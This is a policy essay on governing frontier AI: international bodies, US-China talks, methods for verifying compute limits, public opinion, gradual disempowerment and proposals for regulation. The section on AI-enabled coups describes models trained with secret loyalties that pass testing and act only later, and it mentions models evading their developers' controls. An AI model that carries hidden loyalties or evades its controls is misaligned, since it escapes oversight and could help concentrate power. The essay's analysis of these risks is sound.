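A government can limit the AI developers within its reach, but developers elsewhere will carry on unless their own governments limit them too. By December 2026, states had agreed to study AI together, discuss it and warn one another about accidents, but the United States and China had not agreed to let inspectors into each other's data centres. A limit on frontier AI with no way to verify compliance would have the same weakness as the Biological Weapons Convention.

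### What the existing bodies can do

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts who summarise AI research once a year, in a role similar to the IPCC's for climate change. The other is a global dialogue on AI governance, open to every member state, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. Neither body covers military AI or can force companies to hand over information. For example, the panel can read METR's public assessment of Anthropic, but not the evidence that Anthropic removed from it.

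On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026). A year would be very fast for a treaty. Guterres's term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to do it.

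Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, dated 9 November (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, November 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The signers promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. A company can skip testing it considers inappropriate and still claim to have kept its promise. The alerts could be more useful than the testing promise, given how late Australia heard about the breach of its Medicare portal.

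Government AI institutes, including UK AISI and CAISI, have had an international network since November 2024. Its founding members were nine countries and the EU, but not China. Any agreement on testing would need different teams to get the same results from the same model, and the institutes run joint tests to check whether they do. But they test unreleased models only if companies let them. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is a binding treaty that countries outside Europe can join, but it deals with human rights and democracy and largely leaves out national security.

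| | Gathers facts | Sets norms | Shares incident reports | Inspects | Enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| UN global dialogue | No | Discusses them | No | No | No |
| Network of AI institutes | Yes | Testing methods only | No | No | No |
| Paris Call | No | Yes, voluntary | Promised | No | No |
| Council of Europe convention | No | Yes, binding | No | No | Mostly left to each state |
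| US–China dialogue and channel | Exchanges views | Discusses them | Promised | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes, binding | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The EU is the exception because its 27 members already shared an executive and courts, which had taken decades to build. They also had few frontier developers to protect.

### Whether overlapping bodies help

Political scientists call a collection like this a regime complex, meaning a set of partly overlapping institutions with none in charge of the others. Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term in a 2004 study of the rules on plant genes. Robert Keohane and Victor argued in 2011 that such a complex can suit a problem like climate change better than a single treaty. Willing countries can go ahead without waiting for the rest, members can adapt one agreement without reopening all of them, and the failure of one body doesn't bring down the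 others.

Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs argued in 2007 that fragmentation mostly serves powerful states, because they can take each issue to whichever forum suits them, while weaker states struggle to build alliances across so many separate negotiations.

There is some evidence of this in AI. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In November the United States signed an AI supply-chain agreement with nine countries. *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (曾, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry, when asked about the agreement, objected to closed and exclusive circles. However, China had launched its own cooperation body in July.

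Powerful states sometimes prefer strong forums, however. In the 1980s the United States wanted stronger protection for patents and copyright, so it moved the issue from a UN agency that couldn't punish anyone to the world trade talks. The resulting 1994 agreement lets members retaliate with trade sanctions. The United States probably chooses weak forums for AI more because it dislikes limits than because many forums are available.

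Overlap between international arrangements is useful for gathering facts, because a second panel can catch the first one's mistakes. It is also useful for incident reports, because a warning may get through one channel when another fails. It does more harm when states set limits on frontier AI, because a leading developer that can choose between a strict testing regime and a lenient one is bound only by the lenient one.

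### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi Jinping, whose governments have the most influence over frontier AI, agreed in Beijing in May to start a new round of talks on AI safety. The Biden administration had held one session with China, in Geneva in 2024. In June the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) saw little sign of an arms-control agreement on AI between the two countries. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quotes former officials who think Washington could learn about China's progress and vulnerabilities from the talks. China could presumably learn the same about the United States.

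China and the US held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Beforehand, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, had urged both sides to begin explicitly discussing how to moderate the speed of AI development. Neither government has announced any result on that issue.

Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments agreed to establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The White House said the dialogue would next meet "by November", whereas *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency Xinhua, put the meeting in November.

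Neither the United States nor China has defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, writes that it is unclear what would justify using the channel. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Without a definition, Washington might not consider itself obliged to tell Beijing if an American company's agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers.

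Trump ruled out closer cooperation with China within days. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported his refusal on 2 October, alongside the voluntary accord with six American companies. His position is consistent if he sees the channel as a way to avoid accidents in a race he still intends to win.

In November the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, was more positive. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to share methods of testing advanced models. But on 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

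Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first referred to "any military decisions" and then to "major" military actions and operations, which could exclude a drone's selection of one vehicle to attack. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that AI should always remain under human control but mentions no agreement on military AI, so the public evidence for one is mainly Bessent's account. In 2024 Biden and Xi agreed on a narrower point, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published that agreement.

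It is also unclear whether the promised dialogue took place. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance it, so the leaders' conversation there may have replaced it. Xinhua's account of that meeting doesn't mention a session, and on 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next session as due that month. There appears to be no public report of a session by early December. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

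### From a ban on dangerous uses to a speed limit

Amodei describes several levels of agreement that democracies might reach with authoritarian governments. The lowest is a ban on narrow dangerous uses, the next is testing before release, and a much more ambitious one is a limit on how fast AI can improve itself.

States might agree to ban using AI to design biological weapons or letting it launch nuclear ones. To check that a rival is complying, a state would have to know how the rival uses software, which is very hard. An inspector who looks at a missile system can't tell whether a person will approve each launch, and a software update could remove the need for that approval overnight. A ban can still be worth having if each side wants to keep it anyway. No government wants its own AI to start a nuclear war by mistake, so neither side would gain much by cheating on a ban on AI launches.

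Testing before release requires more checks. Each side would need to know that the other had declared all its powerful models, that competent testers had tried hard to bring out dangerous behaviour, and that the model on sale was the one they had tested. The last is fairly easy to check, because testers can compute a short code, called a hash, from a model's weights, and the code changes if anyone alters them. The Caixin article, by Gilad Abiri, proposes that the two governments discuss requirements before release next, and Bessent's exchange of testing methods would be a start. But a rule about release, like the EU's and China's, would not cover most of a company's own research.

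A speed limit on AI development would have to cover research that uses AI models to improve later ones. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model this way is a small example of such a limit. To check that a foreign company followed a similar rule, inspectors would need to know when training ended and what the company's chips did for the next two weeks. They would also have to distinguish a model that is improving its successor from one that is fixing a customer's website, even though both may be writing code on the same chips.

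Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI have drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous AI research. People could keep using today's safe applications. The draft treats verification as essential because the parties wouldn't trust one another and would need ways to check that each was keeping the agreement. They would have to find the AI chips and then find out what they are being used for.

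### Finding the chips

States could begin by declaring their large data centres and the chips in each. Other states would compare the declarations with satellite images, which show cooling equipment, substations and backup generators, and would probably spot a very large undeclared site before it opened. No international agreement requires such declarations today, but Epoch AI already uses satellite images to track large sites. Small sites are harder to find because they can look like ordinary warehouses.

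Electricity use is another sign of a large computing site. Ten thousand H100 chips and their cooling draw about 14 megawatts, as much as roughly 12,000 American homes. Utilities already measure this, but a foreign government would need access to their meters or would have to look for waste heat from above. Factories use that much power too, so a site of this size could go unnoticed among them. Running at 40% of their top speed, its chips could carry out 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, in about a month. By Epoch AI's middle estimate, enough chips have been smuggled into China to fill 66 such sites.

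*Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of new data centres each may build. This would be one of the easiest limits to check, but it would not apply to existing data centres, and developers would get more out of every gigawatt as chips and algorithms improved.

A register of chips would follow each one from the factory to its owner. Inspectors would then check a random sample of the chips at each declared site. If a fraction f of the registered chips is missing, the chance that a sample of n reveals at least one missing chip is approximately

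P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips registered at a site are missing, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, whether the site has 100,000 chips or a million. But sampling can't find chips that were never on the register. A register started now could count new chips at a few factories, but it would have to rely on owners to declare the millions already sold.

A trusted computer could also help to verify a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within five milliseconds can't be more than 750 kilometres away. Nvidia has developed optional software for checking a chip's location, but no treaty requires it. The method fails if somebody extracts the secret key that identifies the chip, and a chip that stops replying may be broken or hidden.

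### Finding out what the chips are doing

Inspectors inside a data centre could count the chips, trace the cables, read the logs and question the staff. No international body inspects AI data centres this way. The nearest precedent is METR's work at Anthropic, but Anthropic invited METR and decided what the public could read. A state would worry that foreign inspectors might steal a model's weights, which fit on a few portable drives.

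Power use and network traffic can help distinguish training from serving customers without exposing the weights. In a typical large training run, thousands of chips calculate together, exchange results and then calculate again, so their power use rises and falls in step. Chips that serve customers work in smaller groups, and demand changes with the time of day. Operators already record this data, but no foreign government has a right to it. An operator could also disguise a training run by smoothing its power use with batteries or pointless calculations.

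Reinforcement learning is harder to detect from power and traffic data, because a model attempting practice tasks looks much like one answering customers. Agents doing AI research also look like ordinary customer use. These data are therefore best at detecting the older kind of training run and worst at detecting the self-improvement that a speed limit would cover.

Training runs could be recorded more precisely if chips regularly saved snapshots of the weights, as the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023. The developer would also keep the code and data. Inspectors could then repeat the segment of training between two neighbouring snapshots and check whether they got nearly the same result. If a developer invented 5% of a record's 1,000 segments to hide other work, repeating 60 segments chosen at random would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment,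 using 6% of the original run's compute.

Companies already save snapshots of their models during training in case a run crashes, but no international system exists for checking them. The records would also have to account for every hour of computing on the declared chips, or a developer could leave a run out. Even complete records wouldn't reveal training on hidden chips.

With existing tools, two states could probably each verify that the other was keeping to a limit on new gigawatt-scale data centres. To verify a limit on large training runs, they would need access to registers and records. A limit on the speed of AI self-improvement would require all of this and inspectors who understood the research, and they might still miss secret work on algorithms.

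### What nuclear inspectors could count

The New START treaty between the United States and Russia, in force from 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. The two governments exchanged full lists twice a year, gave each missile an identification number and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the hosts told inspectors how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors then chose one missile to check. The hosts could cover the warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing how they worked.

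An earlier treaty is a closer precedent for monitoring chips. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban their intermediate-range missiles, and for 13 years each could keep inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. The inspectors checked vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. Inspectors at the gates of the few factories that make advanced chips could similarly count the chips that leave, without learning how to make them.

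The comparison with nuclear arms control fails in other respects. The same chip can train a dangerous model or translate a menu, whereas a warhead is only a weapon. There are millions of AI chips, mostly privately owned, but only thousands of warheads. A limit on chips becomes less effective every year as algorithms improve, while a limit of 1,550 warheads meant much the same in 2021 as it had in 2011. Under that limit, 50 secret extra warheads would hardly have changed the balance, but a single secret training run might put a country ahead. An AI agreement would therefore need to detect smaller violations sooner, among far more objects.

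Nuclear verification also depended on political goodwill. Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 during the pandemic, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin discussed nuclear arms in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks, discussing nuclear arms* (2026).

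The history of nuclear talks is more encouraging about speed. The first START treaty took nine years to negotiate (1982 to 1991), but New START took only about a year, partly because both sides had trained inspectors and knew which methods worked. The think tank IFP wants the US–China dialogue to prepare verification measures for AI now, and national AI institutes to develop the technical skills. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* proposes starting a UN process on verification before the next major leap in capability, so that states outside the two great powers have a say. *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* predicts that leaders will wait for an emergency and then have to use whatever tools already exist. If so, the US and China could agree only to limits that someone had already learned how to check.

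## How much say the public has, and how it could shrink

Neither the leaders who met in Shenzhen nor the companies that signed the White House accord asked the public how fast AI should develop. People can influence that decision by saying what they want, in polls, elections and courts, or by withholding something that governments and companies need, such as their work. Most Americans say AI is moving too fast, but few of the ways they can say so oblige anyone to act. If AI takes over most work, they will also have less work to withhold.

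### What Americans tell pollsters

AP-NORC, a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% said AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8% too slowly, while about a quarter thought the pace was right. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said it was developing too quickly.

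Other polls in 2026 put the share between 50% and 71%. The high figure comes from an Economist/YouGov poll in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). The low one comes from a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, which Gold (2026) describes in *The public wants a say in AI development*. Fox News asked about the use of AI instead of its development, and six in ten said it was moving too quickly, according to Bevan (2026), in *To AI or Not To AI?*

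Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) finds that 63% hold this view, almost the same share as in the AP-NORC poll, but 16% of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure. Hardly anyone in the AP-NORC poll was undecided, and more people chose "about right" or "too slowly". The polls were seven months apart, so opinion may have changed. But people without a firm view seem mostly to avoid saying "too quickly", so that answer may reflect firmer opinions than the others do.

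Wording matters more when a question contains its own argument. Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns for regulation, reports in its *AI Polling Memo* (2026) that 76% of voters prefer a candidate who supports regulating AI "because the risks it poses are so large". Anyone who answers yes also accepts the reason. The memo also lists a March Ipsos poll in which 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down and 76% agreed that people need to keep up with it. If everyone answered both questions, at least 42% agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since a worker may want AI to slow down and still take a course in it in case it doesn't, but a lobbyist on either side could quote only the figure that supports their position.

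Trump's main argument against slowing down, that China would gain, doesn't seem to persuade most voters. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports a February survey of 1,741 registered voters, who tended to choose rules even when warned that America might lose its lead. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which about eight in ten respondents called keeping AI under human control highly important, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China. Respondents gave up nothing by answering this way, though, and their answers might change if a slowdown hurt their pensions.

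Voters care more about other issues, which is a bigger obstacle to turning these opinions into policy. AI ranked last of 13 issues in the poll of 1,502 voters. Voters who do care about AI have no obvious party to vote for, because 23% of AP-NORC's respondents trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Since few people vote on AI, a politician takes very little risk by ignoring a 64% majority.

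### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is meant to show what the public would think after looking into a question, whereas a poll records what people think before they have done so. Organisers invite thousands of randomly chosen people and draw a group from those who accept, matching it to the population by age, sex, region and education. The members hear from experts and campaigners on different sides, discuss the evidence in small groups with a facilitator, and vote on recommendations. Most people decline the invitation, so people who enjoy meetings are probably overrepresented.

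Belgium held a citizens' panel on AI in early 2024, while it chaired the EU's Council of Ministers. Sixty randomly selected residents met for three weekends between February and April and gave the government nine messages about how Europe should use and regulate the technology. Nobody had to act on them, and the EU's negotiators had settled the content of the AI Act in December 2023, more than two months before the panel first met.

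Meta ran a larger exercise with researchers at Stanford in October 2023. In this online deliberative poll, 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States answered the same questions before and after discussing them. They considered how chatbots should give guidance and how closely they should imitate people. Meta chose the questions, which didn't include how fast to build the next model, and kept the power to make all the decisions.

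Citizens' assemblies can have an effect when somebody has promised to respond to them. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended in 2017 that the country allow abortion, parliament called a referendum, and 66% of voters agreed the following year. The Irish state was able to do what its assembly recommended, whereas a Belgian assembly that voted to halve the pace of frontier AI development would be advising a government whose country has no frontier AI company.

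AI could make these exercises cheaper by summarising evidence and choosing which arguments participants see, but whoever controls the AI could then quietly influence the result. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026) objects to showing voters arguments picked by an unpublished model, because they can't check how it picked them. Athenian democracy depended on citizens having time to take part, and the paper suggests that AI could give many more people that time, although institutions will determine where the free hours go.

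### Elections, strikes, lawsuits and data centres

Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the state assembly, ran for Congress in 2026 and lost after the AI industry made him one of its top targets. The industry's money may not have decided the race, but other politicians will have noticed. Bores has since started an organisation that works on AI, which commissioned the poll of 1,502 voters. Its main finding was that voters in both parties want the public, rather than Silicon Valley billionaires, to decide AI's future.

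Strikes have produced more definite results. About 11,500 film and television writers stopped work for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. Their new contract bars studios from crediting AI as a writer or forcing writers to use it, and requires studios to disclose any AI-generated material they give writers. The contract covers how one industry uses AI and doesn't affect the speed of development. The strike worked because the studios couldn't make their shows without the writers. The AI-company employees who signed July's statement have more of this leverage than almost anyone, at least until AI does their research.

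Lawsuits can force a company to pay for a wrong that the law already recognises. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion for copying pirated books, a record for a copyright case. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent about that much on computing every two weeks in the third quarter of 2026. The settlement didn't require Anthropic to withdraw any model, and no law lets a citizen sue because AI is moving too fast.

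Many people can block AI development most directly through local decisions about land. Large data centres usually need planning permission, and residents can turn out in large numbers when a council votes. The research project Data Center Watch counted $98 billion in American projects that local opposition blocked or delayed between late March and June 2025. That September, Google withdrew a plan for a data centre in Indianapolis minutes before a council vote it seemed likely to lose. By the 2026 midterms, data centres had become a prominent issue in major races.

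However, rejecting a data centre may only move it elsewhere. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected Project Blue, a huge data centre that would have used a lot of water in a desert. The developer redesigned it to use air cooling and pursued it outside the city limits, and in December state regulators approved its electricity supply. Residents had changed the project's water use but hadn't stopped it. Local refusals would slow frontier AI only if so many places refused that developers ran out of good sites, and nobody is coordinating such refusals.

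### Countries with no frontier developer

Most of the world's people can't vote for anyone who governs a frontier company, and their opinions on AI differ from Americans'. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16% of South Koreans. If Washington slowed AI progress to satisfy American voters, the slowdown would also affect people elsewhere who might prefer faster progress, for example because they have few doctors. The US government didn't need approval from any foreign parliament when it cut foreigners off from Claude Fable 5 in June.

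Schoemaker rejects the idea that such countries can only pick a patron, and describes the Africa AI Council as an attempt to negotiate as one digital market instead of fifty-odd separate states. Its supporters compare it to CERN, the physics laboratory that European countries built together because none could justify the cost alone. By buying together, its members could ask for things that a small buyer can't, such as models that work well in African languages, advance notice before a supplier cuts them off, and prompt reports of incidents. Even together, they would be a medium-sized customer, because Africa's whole economy is smaller than France's.

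African states have pooled their purchasing before, and it got them a contract but not priority in delivery. In March 2021, they ordered 220 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's Covid vaccine through a joint trust. Deliveries didn't begin until August, and that summer the company sent Europe doses bottled at a South African factory.

Shared computing would give these countries independence that a contract can't, because their ministries could keep an open-weight model running regardless of what a foreign government ordered. A 14-megawatt site, enough for ten thousand H100 chips, would cost roughly $530 million at the $38 billion per gigawatt that Epoch AI estimates. That is less than 1% of the announced Africa AI Fund, so the countries could afford it even if most of the money never arrives. But OpenAI was already using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s a year ago. Pooling can give these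 countries a say in how they use AI and on what terms, but almost no say in how fast the frontier moves.

### How governments could come to need people less

In 2025 the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that AI will gradually lead institutions to stop responding to people, even if nobody plans it and no law changes. They call this gradual disempowerment. Governments and companies, they reason, serve people partly because they need them. A government needs workers to pay taxes, soldiers to fight and officials to carry out its orders, and a company needs staff and customers. They expect AI to do more and more of this work, better and more cheaply. Competition then pushes each institution to rely on AI, because those that keep people in charge fall behind.

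States that live on oil revenue partly test the first premise, because they need relatively little from their citizens. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most people in such states live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which the World Bank counts as high-income countries and whose citizens lack political power more than money. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Political scientists disagree about whether oil causes autocracy. Michael Ross found in 2001 that it did, while Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over time and found in 2011 that it mostly didn't. The comparison therefore suggests only that a state with its own income can ignore its people.

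Taxes show how the second premise might work. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), which models the EU's 27 members, finds that government deficits worsen when automation reduces labour's share of income, because governments tax labour more heavily than capital. Suppose labour receives a share s of national income, and the government taxes labour income at 35% and capital income at 20%. Its revenue, as a fraction of national income, is

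R = 0.35s + 0.20(1 − s)

If labour's share of national income falls from 60% to 10%, tax revenue drops from 29% of national income to 21.5%. National income growth of 35%, which AI might well provide, would make up for the loss, but workers' share of tax revenue would still fall from 72% to 16%. A government could therefore collect as much as before while depending far less on its workers. *Token Taxes* recommends that governments start taxing AI use before they lose the incentive to look after people. The tax would help pay for public services, but it would also make governments depend more on AI companies for revenue.

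The evidence for this argument is thin so far. Pay and benefits made up around 58% of American gross domestic income in 1970 and a little over half by the early 2020s. The argument predicts a falling share, but most of this decline happened before modern AI. The AI boom can also lower the share by raising chip makers' profits, even if AI doesn't replace any workers. Workers' share of income also doesn't measure their power, since nurses who took a pay cut could still close hospitals by striking.

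Workers' economic importance may also protect democracy less than the argument assumes. Ahlquist and Ntounias (2026) examined 11 cases from this century in which elected governments weakened democracy. Existing unions weren't key to the resistance in any of them, and some major unions collaborated. Either workers' leverage never held these governments back, or it had already declined, in which case AI would be completing a decline that began decades ago.

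### How a small group could seize power

Kulveit's argument doesn't require anyone to have bad intentions. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a faster and more deliberate danger. Seizing a country has always required many people's help, and those people can refuse. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Citizens blocked the way, many soldiers were slow to carry out orders, and lawmakers voted to end martial law within about three hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it credited the public's resistance and the reluctance of soldiers and police.

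AI soldiers and officials might not be reluctant to help someone seize power. Davidson and colleagues describe how a head of state could replace people with AI systems that are openly loyal to one person. A company's leaders or a few engineers could also train models with a secret loyalty that would persist once the army and ministries used them. Or a small group could have sole access to models far better than any others at hacking, weapons design or political strategy. Today's systems couldn't run an army, so this is a forecast. But the US government already buys models from a handful of companies, and testing would be unlikely to reveal a secret loyalty if the model behaved normally until it had a chance to act on it.

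### Votes, property and resistance

Davidson doubts the argument for gradual disempowerment. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, he points out that people will still own the AI. If wages disappear, income will go to those owners, and governments can tax it. He expects this to concentrate power in a few hands rather than take it from everyone. He guesses that extreme concentration is about ten times more likely than a world in which AI does what its developers want but all humans still lose power. He also thinks a gradual problem gives people time to notice and respond. His view offers most of the public limited comfort, since they would still lose power if a few billionaires held it.

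*Also very rough response*, by one of the argument's originators, answers that property rights depend on the state that enforces them. Davidson replied that this is already true. Another participant pointed out that a worker who loses their savings can earn more, but a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. People who live entirely on dividends or benefits would be in the pensioner's position. The same participant noted that most Americans couldn't legally invest in the leading AI companies. Anthropic has since listed its shares, which partly fixes this, but only for people with money to spare.

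Another objection is that votes and courts don't depend on anyone's job. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents, suggests that the remedies for most kinds of disempowerment will be political, since people will still be able to vote and regulate AI. Pensioners are the best evidence for this. They mostly don't work, yet politicians in many democracies fear them because they vote. But they vote in states that still need millions of other people to cooperate. South Korea's parliament was able to vote to lift martial law in December 2024 partly because soldiers hesitated, and a court's ruling has no effect unless someone carries it out.

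People could also keep the vote while it decides less. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how this might happen. Officials find human judgement slow and expensive, so they hand more decisions to AI and gradually forget how to make them. Eventually nobody can contest what the systems do, although elections continue. In the exchange with Davidson, the argument's defender compared this to Britain, where the tax office still collects revenue in the King's name but the King has no say in it. A commenter replied that kings didn't lose power quietly. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and drove out James II, and later kings gave way partly because they remembered what had happened to those two. This is a good objection to the analogy, and it suggests that people will fight before they become figureheads.

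Jedlička stresses this point most, arguing that gradual scenarios leave out conflict. He uses "social singularity" for a sudden change in society that people bring about because they expect a technological one. If enough people expect AI to replace them, they may organise and redirect the technology first, so forecasting their replacement could prevent it. The workers at risk this time include lawyers and programmers, who may be better placed to organise than the weavers of 1811.

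Machine-breaking has had mixed results. When the Luddites smashed textile machines, the British government sent around 12,000 soldiers against them and made the offence punishable by death, and the machines still spread. The farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of 1830 had more success, as farmers in some counties were slow to bring the machines back, but courts hanged 19 of the rioters and transported hundreds to Australia. Jedlička concedes that suppressing a revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades.

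People could therefore win a good deal if they resist while governments still need them as workers, soldiers and officials, but resistance may come too late if they wait until AI can do their work and police the protests. The polls suggest that people are uneasy early enough, but they rank AI low among their concerns, which suggests they aren't yet ready to act.

### Which losses would be lock-in

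Lock-in is a situation that is very hard or impossible to reverse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) applies a similar standard to disempowerment, which it considers permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence over the future and have no realistic way to regain it. Handing decisions to AI doesn't meet that standard as long as people keep the right to decide, something to replace the AI with, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

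| Loss | Could people reverse it? |
|---|---|
| A government refuses to slow AI down | It can change its policy after an election, but nobody can recall the open-weight models released in the meantime |
| A ministry lets AI decide who gets benefits | Yes, while it keeps enough trained staff and a tested alternative |
| Most people can no longer earn a living from work | Probably, if they can still vote and courts can enforce taxes on capital |
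| Elections continue, but no official can overrule the AI systems that run the state | Only with great difficulty, because nobody would know how to govern without them |
| A few people command AI police and soldiers that obey only them | Probably not from inside the country |

Ordinary dictatorships also look permanent to the people living under them, but they can end. *Is democracy a fad* makes a similar point about democracy, which has been spreading for only about two centuries. It notes that ancient Egyptians mummified their dead for some three thousand years and then stopped. Portugal's dictatorship had lasted more than four decades when its own army officers, tired of fighting colonial wars in Africa, overthrew it in a day in April 1974. Dictators also grow old, and their successors quarrel. AI soldiers wouldn't tire of a war, and an AI system that ran the state could serve one successor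 after another without changing sides.

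## The main institutional proposals

An institution strong enough to slow frontier AI could become a power that nobody can remove. For any proposed institution, we therefore need to know who could abuse it, as well as who decides, what they may restrict, what makes them act, how anyone checks that developers comply, and what must be true for it to work.

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) lists three abilities needed to develop AI safely: making each new level of capability safe, judging how dangerous it is, and holding development back when necessary. The least restrictive proposal relies mostly on judging the danger and limiting the damage. The other five add some power to hold development back.

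### Disclosure, liability and defences

Supporters of light rules think governments know too little about AI to choose good limits. They would make companies publish what they know about their models and pay for the harm they cause, while everyone else builds defences, but they would give no official the power to stop a model. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier laws based on disclosure, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

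Amodei writes that many safety advocates, including Anthropic, asked for little more than disclosure because AI's radical effects had not yet appeared and nobody knew what form they would take. Disclosure kept options open and prepared governments to react quickly, but he no longer considers it enough.

Liability gives companies a reason to be careful without an official telling them how. But nobody can sue after a catastrophe that kills everyone, and no company could pay for one that kills millions. In 2024 the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed awarding punitive damages for small accidents that could easily have been disasters. If there is one $1 trillion disaster for every 100 accidents costing $10 million each, then each small accident represents $10 billion of expected loss. A large AI company could pay that, and its insurers would want to know how it trains its models. However, $10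 billion is a thousand times the harm done, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the harm will rarely be constitutional.

Governments could strengthen defences by paying for software repairs, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective masks. A society that can withstand misuse has less reason to restrict access to AI, so this proposal concentrates power less than any other. It offers little protection against a model that its developer can't control. It could work if there is some warning before serious dangers arrive, and if defenders use the three to seven months before open-weight models match a new ability well. AI companies are in the best position to abuse the proposal, because they mostly decide what to disclose.

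### A national law with a speed limit

Amodei's November essay gives five principles for a federal law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, summarises them:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. The government or licensed outsiders test the models, with the power to block training as well as release.
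3. Outside evaluators work inside the companies with employee-like access.
4. A company waits before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
5. Nobody trains or deploys a model beyond certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

The power to block training goes well beyond the draft bill that Anthropic was showing members of Congress in October. That draft would have let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the risk had to be imminent and to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators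 would have had 72 hours to report such a risk to the Commerce Department. AI companies could have paid the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, though an evaluator hoping for another contract would still have had a reason to be lenient.

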